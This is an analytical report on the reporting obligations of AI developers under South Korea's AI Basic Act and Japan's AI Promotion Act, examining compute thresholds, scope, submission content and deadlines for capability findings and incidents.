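# Reporting obligations in South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act

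## The two laws and the kinds of report a government can receive

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and Japan's passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Both laws are mostly about building up an AI industry, but they differ in what a company must tell the government. In South Korea, developers of the largest AI models must submit the results of their safety work to a ministry, whether or not anyone has asked. Japan has no such standing duty. Its government collects information, asks companies for more, and relies on them to cooperate. The difference matters most when a developer discovers that a model can do something dangerous, because a government that learns of it in time may be able to act before anyone is hurt.

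### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Some English texts call South Korea's AI Basic Act the AI Framework Act, because translators use both "basic" and "framework" for the same Korean word. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces the law to a government strategy of December 2019. Park writes as both an insider and a critic, having advised the responsible ministry in 2021 against copying the European Union's AI Act, and teaches law at Seoul National University.

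A South Korean parliamentary subcommittee approved an earlier merged bill in February 2023, but civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to a clause that would have allowed AI products first and regulated them later, and the bill lapsed with that parliament in 2024. The next National Assembly dropped the clause and merged nineteen new bills into one. On 17 December 2024, the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued for passing the bill at once and amending it later, and the Assembly passed it on 26 December.

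The repairs began before the law had even taken effect, which is one reason its dates confuse people.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | The National Assembly passes the Act |
| 21 January 2025 | The government promulgates it as Act No. 20676 |
| 30 December 2025 | The Assembly passes an amendment |
| 20 January 2026 | The government promulgates the amendment as Act No. 21311 |
| 22 January 2026 | The Act takes effect, along with the parts of the amendment that need no further rules |
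| 21 July 2026 | The rest of the amendment takes effect, with a decree to implement it |

The Act had been in force for six months by late July 2026, as 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported from Seoul, but several outlets mistook the July date for its start. 新浪网's *韩国实施全球首部《AI基本法》！生成式AI透明度、水印等迎来新规* (2026), on the Chinese portal Sina, said the whole Act came fully into effect on 22 July 2026. 新浪网's *韩国AI监管法规正式实施，AI产业迎来大考* (2026), on the same portal, said the country's AI regulatory system began operating on 21 July.

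The provisions that took effect in July concern industrial and social policy. *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a review of the new decree by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, lists preference for AI products in public purchasing, help with the cost of AI services for people who struggle to use them, venture funding, and rules for setting up research institutes. None of these changes what a developer must report about safety, so a company that took July as the start date for those duties would be off by half a year.

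Article 1 says the Act aims to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life "while strengthening national competitiveness", as translated in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. (CSET's introduction says the law passed in January 2025, but that is the month it was promulgated.) Most of the text concerns competitiveness. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, reports that lawmakers put the share devoted to promoting industry at 80 to 90%.

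The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) administers the Act. The ministry came out of a merger between a science ministry and a telecoms regulator, and the telecoms side took responsibility for AI. Park thinks the ministry wanted a single law across all industries partly to widen its own authority, though this is hard to check. Whatever its motives, the ministry both receives developers' safety results and has the job of helping those developers grow.

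The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which Article 7 places under the President, steers policy across ministries. The Korean AI Safety Institute (Korean AISI) studies and tests models. It opened in November 2024, a month before the Act passed, and Article 12 now gives it a legal basis. It did not publish its test results for a year and a half, but in June 2026 it decided to start releasing them in stages, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). Developers submit their safety results to the Minister of Science and ICT, not to the institute.

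The Act does not cover defence and national security. In November 2026, 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the Presidential Council wants separate legislation for them.

### Which Korean rules bind

An official or a compliance lawyer who reads only the Act will miss most of the detail, because South Korean rules on AI sit in four layers:

- The Act itself, which only the National Assembly can change. It binds.
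- The Enforcement Decree, a presidential decree that fills in what the Act leaves open. A draft goes out for public comment and then through legal review and the Cabinet. It binds too.
- Ministerial notices, in which MSIT sets out methods and procedures where the Act has delegated that task. These also bind.
- Guidelines, which MSIT publishes to explain how it reads the rest. These do not bind anyone.

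Article 32, the safety duty for the largest models, shows how the layers fit together. The Act requires the developer to identify, assess and reduce risks, run a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results. The Enforcement Decree sets the size threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations of training. A ministerial notice is to specify how to carry out the duty, and MSIT released a draft for comment in 2026 (the Draft Notice).

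Much of what is known in English about that draft comes from BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a filing of 24 August 2026 by a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. BSA wants lighter rules and asked MSIT to hold the draft back, but the filing quotes the draft article by article, so it is usable evidence of the wording even for a reader who discounts the complaints. It also shows how much depends on the third layer. For example, the 24-hour deadline for a first incident report is in the Draft Notice, not in the Act.

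*South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a note on the drafts by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the guidelines as non-binding but "intended to shape implementation". A company may lawfully depart from them, but the ministry that wrote them will also judge whether the company has met its duty. Park goes further and argues that MSIT used its decree and guidelines to change the meaning of the law. In Park's reading, the Assembly meant to protect the people whom AI affects, but the decree and guidelines instead protect "users", including businesses that buy AI and use it on other people.

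South Korea's Act may also change. In March 2026 MSIT set up a working group to review it, including Article 32. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, a power its sponsors think the present law lacks. *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (김, 2026) reported that MSIT has also convened about 25 people from companies, institutes and universities to help write a national AI safety plan by a target date of December 2026.

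### Japan's AI Promotion Act

The Diet passed Japan's AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. It was promulgated as Act No. 53 and took effect on 4 June, except for the chapters on a national AI plan and on the body that draws it up. Those chapters took effect later, on a date that the Cabinet had to set within three months.

The full name of Japan's AI Promotion Act summarizes its contents fairly: it promotes AI research, development and use. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), gives the purpose as better lives for citizns and sound development of the economy. Japanese Law Translation's one-page *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* gives the government's reasons, which are that Japan is "lagging behind in AI development and use", many citizens are uneasy about the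 technology, and the country should become the friendliest place in the world to develop and use it.

Article 3 of Japan's AI Promotion Act states that misused AI can assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright, and it calls for transparency in development and use. But the Act sets no size threshold, lists no risky uses, requires no filings from companies and imposes no penalties. The government is to write guidelines in line with international norms, and it may give guidance and advice. Under Japanese law, such administrative guidance is a request that recipients may decline.

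The AI Strategic Headquarters is the top body under Japan's AI Promotion Act. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the Minister for AI Strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. It drafts the national plan and coordinates the ministries, while the Cabinet Office does the staff work. The Act doesn't mention Japan's AI Safety Institute (the Japanese AISI), so any information the institute gets from developers has to come through an arrangement outside the Act.

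### Two middle powers

South Korea and Japan are middle powers in AI. They are rich countries with strong technology industries and diplomatic influence, but most of the companies that build the most capable models are based elsewhere. These companies, called frontier developers, are mainly American, and their closest competitors are mainly Chinese. Few firms outside the United States and China have the computing power, money and specialists needed to train such models.

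Both governments recognise the gap. Japan's government acknowledges in its summary that the country is lagging. South Korea's plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers and cites American and Chinese plans of July 2025 as background. The first four of its twelve fields of work are computing infrastructure, next-generation technology, talent and models, which seem to be things frontier developers already have. South Korea does compete well in some digital markets. Park cites an estimate that the domestic firm Naver had 63% of the search market in 2025 against Google's 30%, although success in search is very different from success in frontier AI.

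The people who first learn that a new model is dangerous will usually be outside South Korea and Japan, under another country's laws. The two governments can make rules for a company that sells to their residents, but if they shut that company out, their own industries would lose access to the best models. Park writes that the South Korean government carefully considered the views of American technology firms while drafting its rules, because of the alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and the need to keep access to those firms' technology.

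### What a company might tell a government

Imagine that a developer is testing a new model before release. It could have three quite different things to tell an official.

It might have a capability finding, which is evidence that the model can do something dangerous, whether or not any harm has occurred. An example would be a closed test in which the model broke into a replica of a bank's network without human help.

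A report might describe a company's safety measures. For example, a company might report that it tests every model for hacking ability, rated one model as high risk, and added a filter that blocks requests to attack networks. The results that developers submit under Article 32 of the Korean Act are reports of this kind.

Or it might have an incident to report, which is something that has already gone wrong outside the laboratory. For example, a customer's copy of the model might have locked a hospital out of its patient records two months after release.

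A law that secures one of these kinds of report need not secure the others, though people tend to call them all "reporting". An account of safety measures can be detailed and truthful and still omit the bank test if the rules require the company to describe how it manages risk but not what it found. Incident reports are even less likely to cover the test, because the Draft Notice defines an AI-related safety incident as a case where a risk "is actually realized", or serious harm to public safety arises, through a malfunction or a similar cause. In the bank test, nobody was harmed and nothing malfunctioned, since the model did what the testers had set it to do. A government would have to learn of that finding some other way before the hospital loses its records.

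It also matters who makes the first move. Some reports a company must send unprompted; others it sends only in answer to a request. An unprompted duty puts the burden on the party that has the knowledge. A power to ask works only if an official already knows enough to put the question, and an official who has never heard of the model, or of the test, has nothing to ask about. South Korea uses both methods: Article 32 requires a submission without any request, and Article 40 lets MSIT open an investigation. Japan has only the second, and in a mild form. Articles 16 and 25 have the government gather information and let it seek cooperation, while Article 7 obliges businesses to cooperate with government measures. (A company can always pick up the telephone of its own accord in either country, but then everything depends on its goodwill.)

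### Five questions for every procedure

A reporting channel is a route by which information passes from a company to a government. Five questions are enough to describe one and to compare it with another:

1. Who reports? It could be the company that trained the model, one that modified it, or one that merely built a product on it.
2. What triggers the report? Possible triggers include a model's size, an event, or a letter from an official.
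3. What must the report contain? A description of procedures is much less informative than the test results themselves.
4. By when must it arrive? A deadline also needs a starting point, such as the day the company first suspected a problem or the day it was sure.
5. What is the penalty for silence? It may be a fine, an order to stop, bad publicity, or nothing.

A channel can fail on any one of these, even if it is strict on the rest. The Draft Notice, for example, gives companies 24 hours to report an incident, which BSA objects is far too short. But BSA also points out that the draft does not settle which company in the chain has to report, or whether the 24 hours run from suspicion or from confirmation. An operator may therefore be unsure, BSA notes, whether the 24 hours have started.

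## Which AI falls under South Korea's safety duty

Article 32 of the Korean Act applies to very little AI, and when the Act took effect the government thought it applied to none. The Enforcement Decree sets three conditions:

1. The AI's cumulative training compute, meaning all the calculation that went into training it, is at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs).
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
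3. It creates a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

AI that meets all three conditions is covered. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) places the conditions in Article 24 of the final decree. They were in Article 23 of the drafts, which is the number older commentary cites. 김동원's ZDNet Korea article *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026) confirms that an AI must meet all three. BSA lists the same conditions but claims a page later that any AI above 10^26 FLOPs is in scope, which can't be right unless the other two conditions have no effect.

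Under the final decree, AI must meet all three conditions, so a model below the compute threshold is out of scope even if it meets the other two. The Seoul law firm Lee & Ko, in a summary published by the legal directory Chambers (2025), read the September 2025 draft the same way. An early summary by Baker Botts instead described the draft as covering systems above 10^26 FLOPs "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which would have let MSIT apply the duty to a dangerous model of any size.

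### Who judges the second and third conditions

Anyone with the right figures can check the first condition, but the other two require judgement. Under the September 2025 draft, as Chambers reported it, the Minister of Science and ICT would have published criteria reflecting the state of the technology and the degree of risk. The final decree instead states the two conditions in its own text. Shin & Kim describe a procedure for companies to ask the minister whether their product is high-impact AI, a separate category, but mention no such procedure for covered AI.

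The developer presumably judges first whether its AI falls under the safety duty, because it has to decide whether to submit anything. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a briefing for exporters from the US government's International Trade Administration, a developer can get guidance on its case from a help desk. MSIT can later investigate and disagree, and a court could make the final decision.

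The "most advanced" standard changes over time, so a model that meets it in 2026 may no longer meet it by 2028. Its developer could then argue that the duty has lapsed, even though the model is as capable as before. The third condition has a different weakness. 김종성 and 홍준호 (2026) point out in *인공지능기본법상 안전 개념에 대한 법적 연구* that the Act uses "safety" in several provisions but never defines it, which leaves the scope of the safety duty unsettled. Lee also reports that the standard for "high-performance" AI, a common label for covered AI, is still unclear.

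The third condition is also somewhat circular, because whether a company must look for dangers depends partly on what it would find if it looked. The developer whose model broke into a replica of a bank's network during a closed test has about the best evidence anyone could have that the model threatens people broadly and seriously. That finding should help to bring the model under the duty, but only the developer has it. A rival that never ran the test could say in good faith that it knows of no such risk, and its equally dangerous model might stay outside the duty.

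### Working out the compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with decimal points. The threshold is a total number of operations, but several sources mistake it for a speed. Lee defines FLOPs as operations per second, and so does an English translation of MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release on the draft. No computer in the world comes near the threshold number of operations per second, but a large cluster can reach that total in a few months.

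The usual estimate for a language model is:

*training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training works out how to correct the error. Only active parameters count because many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token.

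| Example | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | At least 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Smaller model | 0.5 trillion | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Smaller model after 6 × 10^25 of further training | 0.5 trillion | 35 trillion | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Sparse model with 1 trillion parameters in all | 0.05 trillion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No |

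The press could describe both the first and last examples as "trillion-parameter models", yet one took twenty times as much computation as the other. An official therefore can't tell from the reported parameter count which models have crossed the threshold.

The formula is not the only way to calculate the total. According to Baker Botts, the draft guidelines of September 2025 offered three methods, which were theoretical estimation, an empirical or statistical method, and hardware logs. For example, hardware logs might show that a developer ran 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at an average of 40% of that speed. Together the chips would perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in five million seconds, or about 58 days. At 35% of top speed, the same run would total 8.75 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. For a model near the threshold, the choice of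 method could determine whether its developer has any obligation to the ministry.

### What counts towards the total

Article 3(2) of the Draft Notice, which BSA quotes, has two rules for counting computation. The first includes "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". Pre-processing means preparing the data, for instance by using a model to filter out bad text. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

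On a plain reading, the rule would also cover reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Generating these attempts takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, and the formula above leaves out any attempts that the developer generates and then discards. For the half-trillion-parameter model in the table, generating 60 trillion tokens of attempts would take 6 × 10^25 FLOPs, enough to bring the total over the threshold. A developer that counted only its first long training run would wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.

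The second rule instead lowers a developer's total, by letting it leave out any calculation that made "no substantial contribution" to what the AI can do. This would probably cover training runs that crashed or that the developer abandoned. Excluding them seems fair, since a failed run doesn't make a model more dangerous. But BSA objects that the draft does not define a substantial contribution, and near the threshold a small exclusion can bring a developer below it. A developer with a total of 1.05 × 10^26 that excludes 6 × 10^24 as wasted, under 6% of its calculations, ends up at 9.9 × 10^25 and falls outside the safety duty.

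It isn't always clear which computation counts toward a model's total. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests takes computation but arguably adds no capability, so a developer might leave it out. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is also unclear. The small model gains much of the large one's ability, but it isn't obvious whether any of the large model's compute counts toward the small model's total. The wording BSA quotes doesn't settle either case. In both, the developer calculates the total first, and MSIT would need the developer's records to check it.

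### Taking on the duty by modifying someone else's model

Article 32 can also bind companies other than the original developer. Under Article 3(1)2 of the Draft Notice, a business takes on the whole duty if it substantially modifies an AI and the AI becomes covered AI as a result.

Suppose one company trains the half-trillion-parameter model with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOPs and lets others download it. A second company trains it further with another 6 × 10^25 FLOPs, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26, and sells the result in South Korea. If the new model also meets the other two conditions, the second company must meet all of Article 32's requirements over the AI's whole lifecycle. The first company has no duties under Article 32 because its model is below the threshold.

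BSA complains that the draft does not define "substantial modification" and warns that fine-tuning is routine. The Korean version of its filing is also imprecise, using two different words, 실질적 and 상당한, for the kind of change that counts. Still, few ordinary businesses seem likely to cross the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs by accident. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. The model is 5.5 × 10^25 FLOPs below the threshold, so a company would need more than 18 trillion tokens to reach it, which is more than the original developer used. An accident is likely only if the original model's training compute was just under the threshold. Even then, the company doing the fine-tuning might not know it had crossed, because it would need the original developer's total to calculate its own.

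BSA's better objection is that modifying a model doesn't give a company access to the original training data, architecture, earlier test results or known limitations, yet the company would have to document all of these. BSA wants the modifier to answer only for risks that its own changes create.

This is reasonable for training records but much weaker for capability findings, because testing whether a model can break into a network requires the model and some skilled testers, not its training data. A company able to pay for 6 × 10^25 FLOPs of training can probably pay for that testing too. Some dangerous abilities come from the original and later training combined, but under BSA's remedy each company would answer only for its own share, so nobody would have to assess the finished model.

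The draft rule may also have a gap. As BSA describes it, the duty passes to a business that turns an AI *into* covered AI. Read literally, this excludes a business that uses a small amount of fine-tuning to strip the safeguards from a model that is already covered. Yet that business may have raised the risk more than a company that further trained a model on trillions of tokens of harmless text.

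A model could also fall outside the duty until it is released. Shin & Kim describe an AI developer under the Act as someone who develops AI and provides it, and present the Act's rules as applying when an operator provides high-impact, generative or high-performance AI. On that reading, a model that a company keeps for its own researchers might not be in scope, even though Article 32, once it applies, requires risk assessment across the whole lifecycle. Many findings about a model's capabilities will come before release.

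### Which models are covered

On the day the Act took effect in January 2026, Jie (2026) reported in the Korea Herald article *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government believed no existing model, in South Korea or abroad, met the criteria. That would include any national foundation models that existed at the time, which are large general-purpose models that Korean companies build with state backing.

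Jie gives no compute figure for any model and does not say which condition the leading foreign models failed. If they all used less than 10^26 FLOPs, the next generation could be covered simply by using more compute. But if some had passed 10^26 and the government thought they failed on technology or risk, then the second and third conditions are very hard to meet, and more compute alone won't bring a model into scope.

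By the formula, a Korean model with 30 billion active parameters would need over 550 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Even one with 200 billion would need about 83 trillion, over four times as many as the largest model in the table used. A Korean company would therefore have to train a much larger model, or train for much longer, before its model might meet the first condition. Checking whether a model meets that condition requires its active parameter count and training token count, not just its total size.

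The January statement covered only models that existed then, so developers shouldn't rely on it for anything they have released since. 김동원 set out the three conditions on 14 November 2026 without naming a model or company that meets them, and BSA, whose members include OpenAI, named none in August either. Neither account is an MSIT ruling, and a developer could have concluded privately that its model is covered. But if the government's January view still holds, Article 32 currently requires nobody to send the ministry anything, and a capability finding would have to reach the ministry some other way.

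### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The threshold uses training computation as a rough proxy for risk, because models trained with more computation have tended to be able to do more, including more harmful things. MSIT said it chose 10^26 operations in light of advances in AI and rules abroad. It noted that California's frontier AI law uses the same figure, while the EU's AI Act uses 10^25.

The Korean threshold is ten times the European one. The smaller model in the table, at 4.5 × 10^25 FLOPs, is well above the European threshold but less than halfway to the Korean one. Article 32 would not apply to it even if its developer found that it could break into a bank's network.

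Several kinds of model could be dangerous and stay below 10^26. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved each year (a round number for illustration), then within a year a developer could match the 1.2 × 10^26 model with 6 × 10^25 and fall outside the duty. A model distilled from a larger one may also stay below the threshold, if the larger model's compute doesn't count. A specialised model, such as one for designing proteins, may stay below it too, because it can be risky in its own field with much less training than a general-purpose model needs. A model can also do better on a hard task by reasoning for longer once it is in use, and that computation doesn't count because it isn't training.

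ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute does not reliably predict risk and that the Assembly should drop it from Article 32. ITIF, a Washington think tank that criticises the Act's regulatory side, instead wants the Korean AISI to test deployed models in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings, so that oversight is based on actual performance. Lee reports similar calls for rules based more on risk and performance.

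ITIF is right that the proxy is weak, but its proposed replacement, testing deployed models, would find dangers after the public already has access to the models. Testing could catch a hacking ability that the developer missed, which would be valuable, but it would do little about one that the developer found before release and kept secret.

The main advantage of a numerical threshold is that a company can apply it early. A developer plans its training runs in advance and knows roughly how many FLOPs they will use, so it can tell months ahead whether it is likely to cross 10^26, even though it can't yet know what the finished model will be able to do. A threshold also spares small companies from having to argue about whether their products are advanced or dangerous, and it lets the ministry, which cannot test every model on the market, check records instead.

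The Korean design gives up some of the advantages of a compute threshold, however. A developer above 10^26 operations still has to decide whether its technology is among the most advanced and whether the risk is broad and serious, so the threshold doesn't give it certainty. A dangerous model below 10^26 falls outside the duty, however serious its risks are judged to be. If the other two conditions were alternatives to the compute test, they could cover the most dangerous models it misses. Because they apply in addition to it, they can only exempt models above the threshold.

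Other governments combine the criteria differently. 김동원 notes that the EU considers a model's capabilities and reach, and that some American states also consider the developer's size. New York has begun registering the companies that its AI safety law will cover from next year, so officials will know whom to ask. In Korea, 안 reports that Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party and others introduced an amendment bill on 3 August 2026 that would let the state designate dangerous models. The bill would move further away from compute as a criterion, so it could cover a small but dangerous model. But the state would first have to learn that the model was dangerous, often from the developer's own tests. A designation power and a duty to report capability findings would therefore work much better together than either would alone.

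### Models or systems

It is also unclear whether the test applies to models or systems. BSA distinguishes a model, the underlying technology, from a system, which combines one or more models with other parts for a particular use. One language model might be part of hundreds of systems, such as translation apps and chatbots. BSA wants MSIT to confirm that Article 32 applies to models, because training compute is a property of the model. MSIT's working group on the Act is due to consider this question and whether compute is still the right criterion.

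The existing wording suggests instead that the duty applies to systems. ITIF notes that "AI system" is the Act's defined term and that Article 32 uses it, and 김동원 also describes the duty as applying to systems. If a system's compute includes that of the model inside it, then a translation app built on the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model also meets the first condition. The app's maker would have to rely on the other two conditions to avoid the duty. Nobody has said whether the compute of two 6 × 10^25 FLOP models in one system should be added together.

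BSA has the better argument if the goal is to get capability findings to the ministry. The model's developer runs the most thorough tests, and MSIT would learn more from one submission by that developer than from hundreds by app makers who never saw the results. But a model-only duty would have to prevent the developer from assessing the model only without tools. A language model with no tools can only produce text, while the same model with a web browser and the ability to run programs might break into a network by itself. A developer that assessed only the bare model might truthfully report a low risk, even though its customers would connect the model to many tools soon afterward.

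## What a developer must submit to the South Korean ministry

A developer whose AI meets the three conditions has to do the following under Article 32 of the Korean Act:

1. Identify, assess and reduce risks across the AI's whole life cycle.
2. Set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to AI-related safety incidents.
3. Submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

The Act leaves the details to a ministerial notice. MSIT was still consulting on a draft in August 2026, and by early December there was no report that it had adopted the notice. A developer with covered AI must already submit its results to the minister, but there seems to be no binding rule on what to include or when to submit them.

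### Two drafts of the notice

MSIT first drafted the notice in 2025. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025), a bulletin from a Seoul law firm, dates that draft to 17 September, nine days after the draft Enforcement Decree. MSIT released it along with a notice on high-impact AI and five guidelines. (Baker Botts dates the whole package to 8 September, which is probably right only for the decree.)

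MSIT then went ahead with the decree without the notice. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology closes consultation*, an entry in a database of technology rules, MSIT consulted on the decree from 12 November to 22 December 2025. The President signed the decree on 21 January 2026, a day before it took effect. On 22 January, MSIT released a guideline on AI safety, which Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* describes as a reference to help companies comply. Five days later, the law firm Cooley still expected further rules and guidelines to specify the duties for high-performance AI, according to its briefing *South Korea's AI Basic Act: Overview and Key Takeaways* (2026).

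MSIT put a notice out for comment again in 2026, and BSA responded on 24 August. The Korean version of BSA's filing calls the notice a 제정안, a draft of a new rule rather than an amendment, so the 2025 draft seems never to have taken effect. In November, 김동원 described the steps in Article 32 without mentioning the notice, but this is weak evidence either way because most of 김동원's article is about other countries.

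### Risk work inside the company

The definition of risk affects which risks a company looks for and can therefore report. Bae, Kim & Lee report that the 2025 draft defined risk as the possibility that using the AI could infringe fundamental rights or endanger public safety, limited to what was technically foreseeable. The 2026 definition, as BSA quotes it, covers the likelihood and potential severity of harm to a person's life, body or fundamental rights. It has no foreseeability limit, but the January guideline, in Digital Policy Alert's summary, still concerns "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

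A foreseeability limit would matter most for abilities that nobody expected. A developer that thinks it far-fetched that its model could break into a bank's network could decide not to test for that ability, and would then have nothing to report. The risk is plainly foreseeable once a test has shown that the model can do it.

Assessing a risk means judging its likelihood and severity, and the likelihood depends heavily on whether the developer counts its own safeguards. Suppose criminals would make 1,000 attempts a year to break into banks with the model, and 70% would succeed, resulting in 700 break-ins. If a filter blocks 99% of the attempts, ten get through and about seven succeed. The developer could honestly rate the remaining risk as low, but the model would be as good at hacking as before, and a thief who copied it without the filter could use all of that ability. Neither BSA's quotations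 from the Draft Notice nor the summary of the guideline makes clear whether a company must report the risk before safeguards, after them, or both.

It's also unclear what testing the assessment requires. An early commentary from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, expressed hope that MSIT would consider two international standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. Both concern how an organisation manages AI risk, and neither prescribes a test of whether a model can hack a network or help someone make a weapon. Baker Botts reports that the 2025 package drew on American, European and Korean frameworks, and that its draft safety guideline included good practice for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming would be a good way to find dangerous abilities, but the good practice in the guideline isn't binding.

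The incident system could also reveal new capabilities, because a company that monitors its customers' use might see the model do something its own testers never saw. If the event counts as an AI-related safety incident, the Draft Notice would require a first report within 24 hours. If nobody was harmed, the company might record the discovery in its risk assessment, and MSIT would learn of it only through the Article 32 results.

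BSA argues that if companies have to report every risk that materialises, they may assess fewer risks in the first place. The incentive is real, but the Draft Notice's definition of risk doesn't depend on what a company chose to assess. A developer that left hacking off its list would still have to report a serious hacking incident. The omission would only keep the developer from learning about the danger beforehand, when an official would most want to know about it.

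### Test results or a description of the process

The Korean term that 김동원 uses for the "results" a developer must submit, 이행 결과, means the results of carrying out the duty, not test results in particular. Cooley translates it as "implementation outcomes". A developer could read this narrowly and report only that it had done what the Act requires by running an assessment, putting someone in charge and installing a filter. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the submission in a similar way, as evidence that the company identifies, assesses and reduces risks.

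A better reading is that the results a developer must submit are a list of the risks it identified and its judgement of how serious each one is. A company that tells the minister only that it carried out an assessment has left out the result. The developer whose model broke into the replica bank would therefore have to list cyberattacks as a risk and say how serious it judged that risk to be. This reading is also closer to the general aim of rules on frontier AI, which 김동원 describes as making developers explain what risks they found and what they did about them.

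Even so, a developer could probably comply by writing "cyberattack risk: high before safeguards, low after." An official could tell from that line that the developer took hacking seriously, but not that the model had broken into a replica of a bank's network without help, or that the previous model had rarely managed to. The Act's wording doesn't clearly require the developer to report either fact.

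MSIT may ask for more in its guideline. Bae, Kim & Lee list the headings in the 2025 draft guideline, which covered how to document the results, what to consider when preparing the documents, what evidence to supply and how to submit it. The evidence could well include test reports. But a company may lawfully depart from a guideline, and BSA complains that the Draft Notice leaves unclear how it relates to MSIT's existing guidelines. Unless the final notice requires test results, a developer has a respectable legal argument for withholding them.

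### When the results are due

Article 32 sets no date for the first submission and no interval for later ones. The 2025 draft notice did, according to Baker Botts:

| Event | Deadline in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| "Confirmation", presumably that the AI is covered | Three months |
| A material change or a new risk | One month |
| A serious incident | Seven days |
| After the first submission | Every year |

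The one-month rule for new risks is the closest thing to a deadline for capability findings in any known version of the Korean rules. Suppose a developer confirms on 1 March 2027 that its model is covered. The bank test takes place on 20 April, the developer releases the model on 10 May, and the first submission is due on 1 June. The ministry could receive the finding 42 days after the test and three weeks after the release. If the one-month rule also applied before the first submission, the deadline would be 20 May, still ten days after the release.

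The rule would have made a much bigger difference if the developer had run the bank test on 2 June, the day after its first submission. It would then have had to report the new risk by 2 July. With only a yearly submission, it could have waited until June 2028.

The 2026 draft may have dropped the one-month rule. BSA describes three deadlines in the draft for incident reports but mentions none for routine submissions or new risks. Since BSA objects at length to the incident deadlines, its silence might mean that the draft has no other deadlines or that its members could accept them. Either way, no known text has required a developer to report a capability finding immediately.

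The meaning of "new" is also somewhat open to argument. A developer that listed cyberattacks as a risk in its first submission could say that a better score on a hacking test is new evidence about a risk it had already reported, not a new risk. The 2025 draft's other trigger, a material change, might cover the case if the developer had retrained the model. It would fit less well if the model had stayed the same and the testers had found a better way to use it.

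### Before release and inside the company

Article 32 covers the whole AI life cycle, and BSA accepts that this includes development and training. Once the duty applies, a developer can't leave out a risk because it found the risk before release. But a company could be required to look back at its early work without having to report while that work is going on.

The main obstacle is who counts as a developer. On Shin & Kim's reading, if only a company's own engineers use its model, the company doesn't have to submit anything to the minister until it offers the model to someone else. Even if the company discovered in the first week that the model could break into networks, it could legally use the model for six months without telling anyone.

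There is modest evidence that the safety duties do cover systems used only internally. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's summary, the draft transparency guideline, which covers labels on AI output, exempts systems that a company uses exclusively for internal business. Their summary of the draft safety guideline lists no such exemption, which suggests that MSIT may have chosen not to include one. However, the summary may have left out an exemption, and a company that falls outside the Act altogether doesn't need one.

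When a developer's duty begins also depends on when it has to count the computation used in training. Bae, Kim & Lee report that the draft safety guideline addressed this timing, but they don't give the rule. If a developer has to count only when training ends, its duty can't begin before then, but if it has to count during training, the duty could begin partway through a run, perhaps months before release. The earlier start would give the ministry time to prepare only if the results were also due before release. Under the 2025 draft's three-month deadline they often wouldn't be, and Article 32 doesn't make release conditional on the ministry's approval.

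### Form, readers and secrecy

The 2025 draft guideline came with forms and checklists, according to Baker Botts, and the January 2026 guideline includes a submission procedure, so a company can expect some kind of template. Under the 2025 package, companies were also expected to keep their records and cooperate if the ministry wanted to verify them, so the submission would contain only part of what they kept on file. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that many foreign companies must appoint a domestic agent in South Korea to handle the submission. That agent may have only the information that head office sends.

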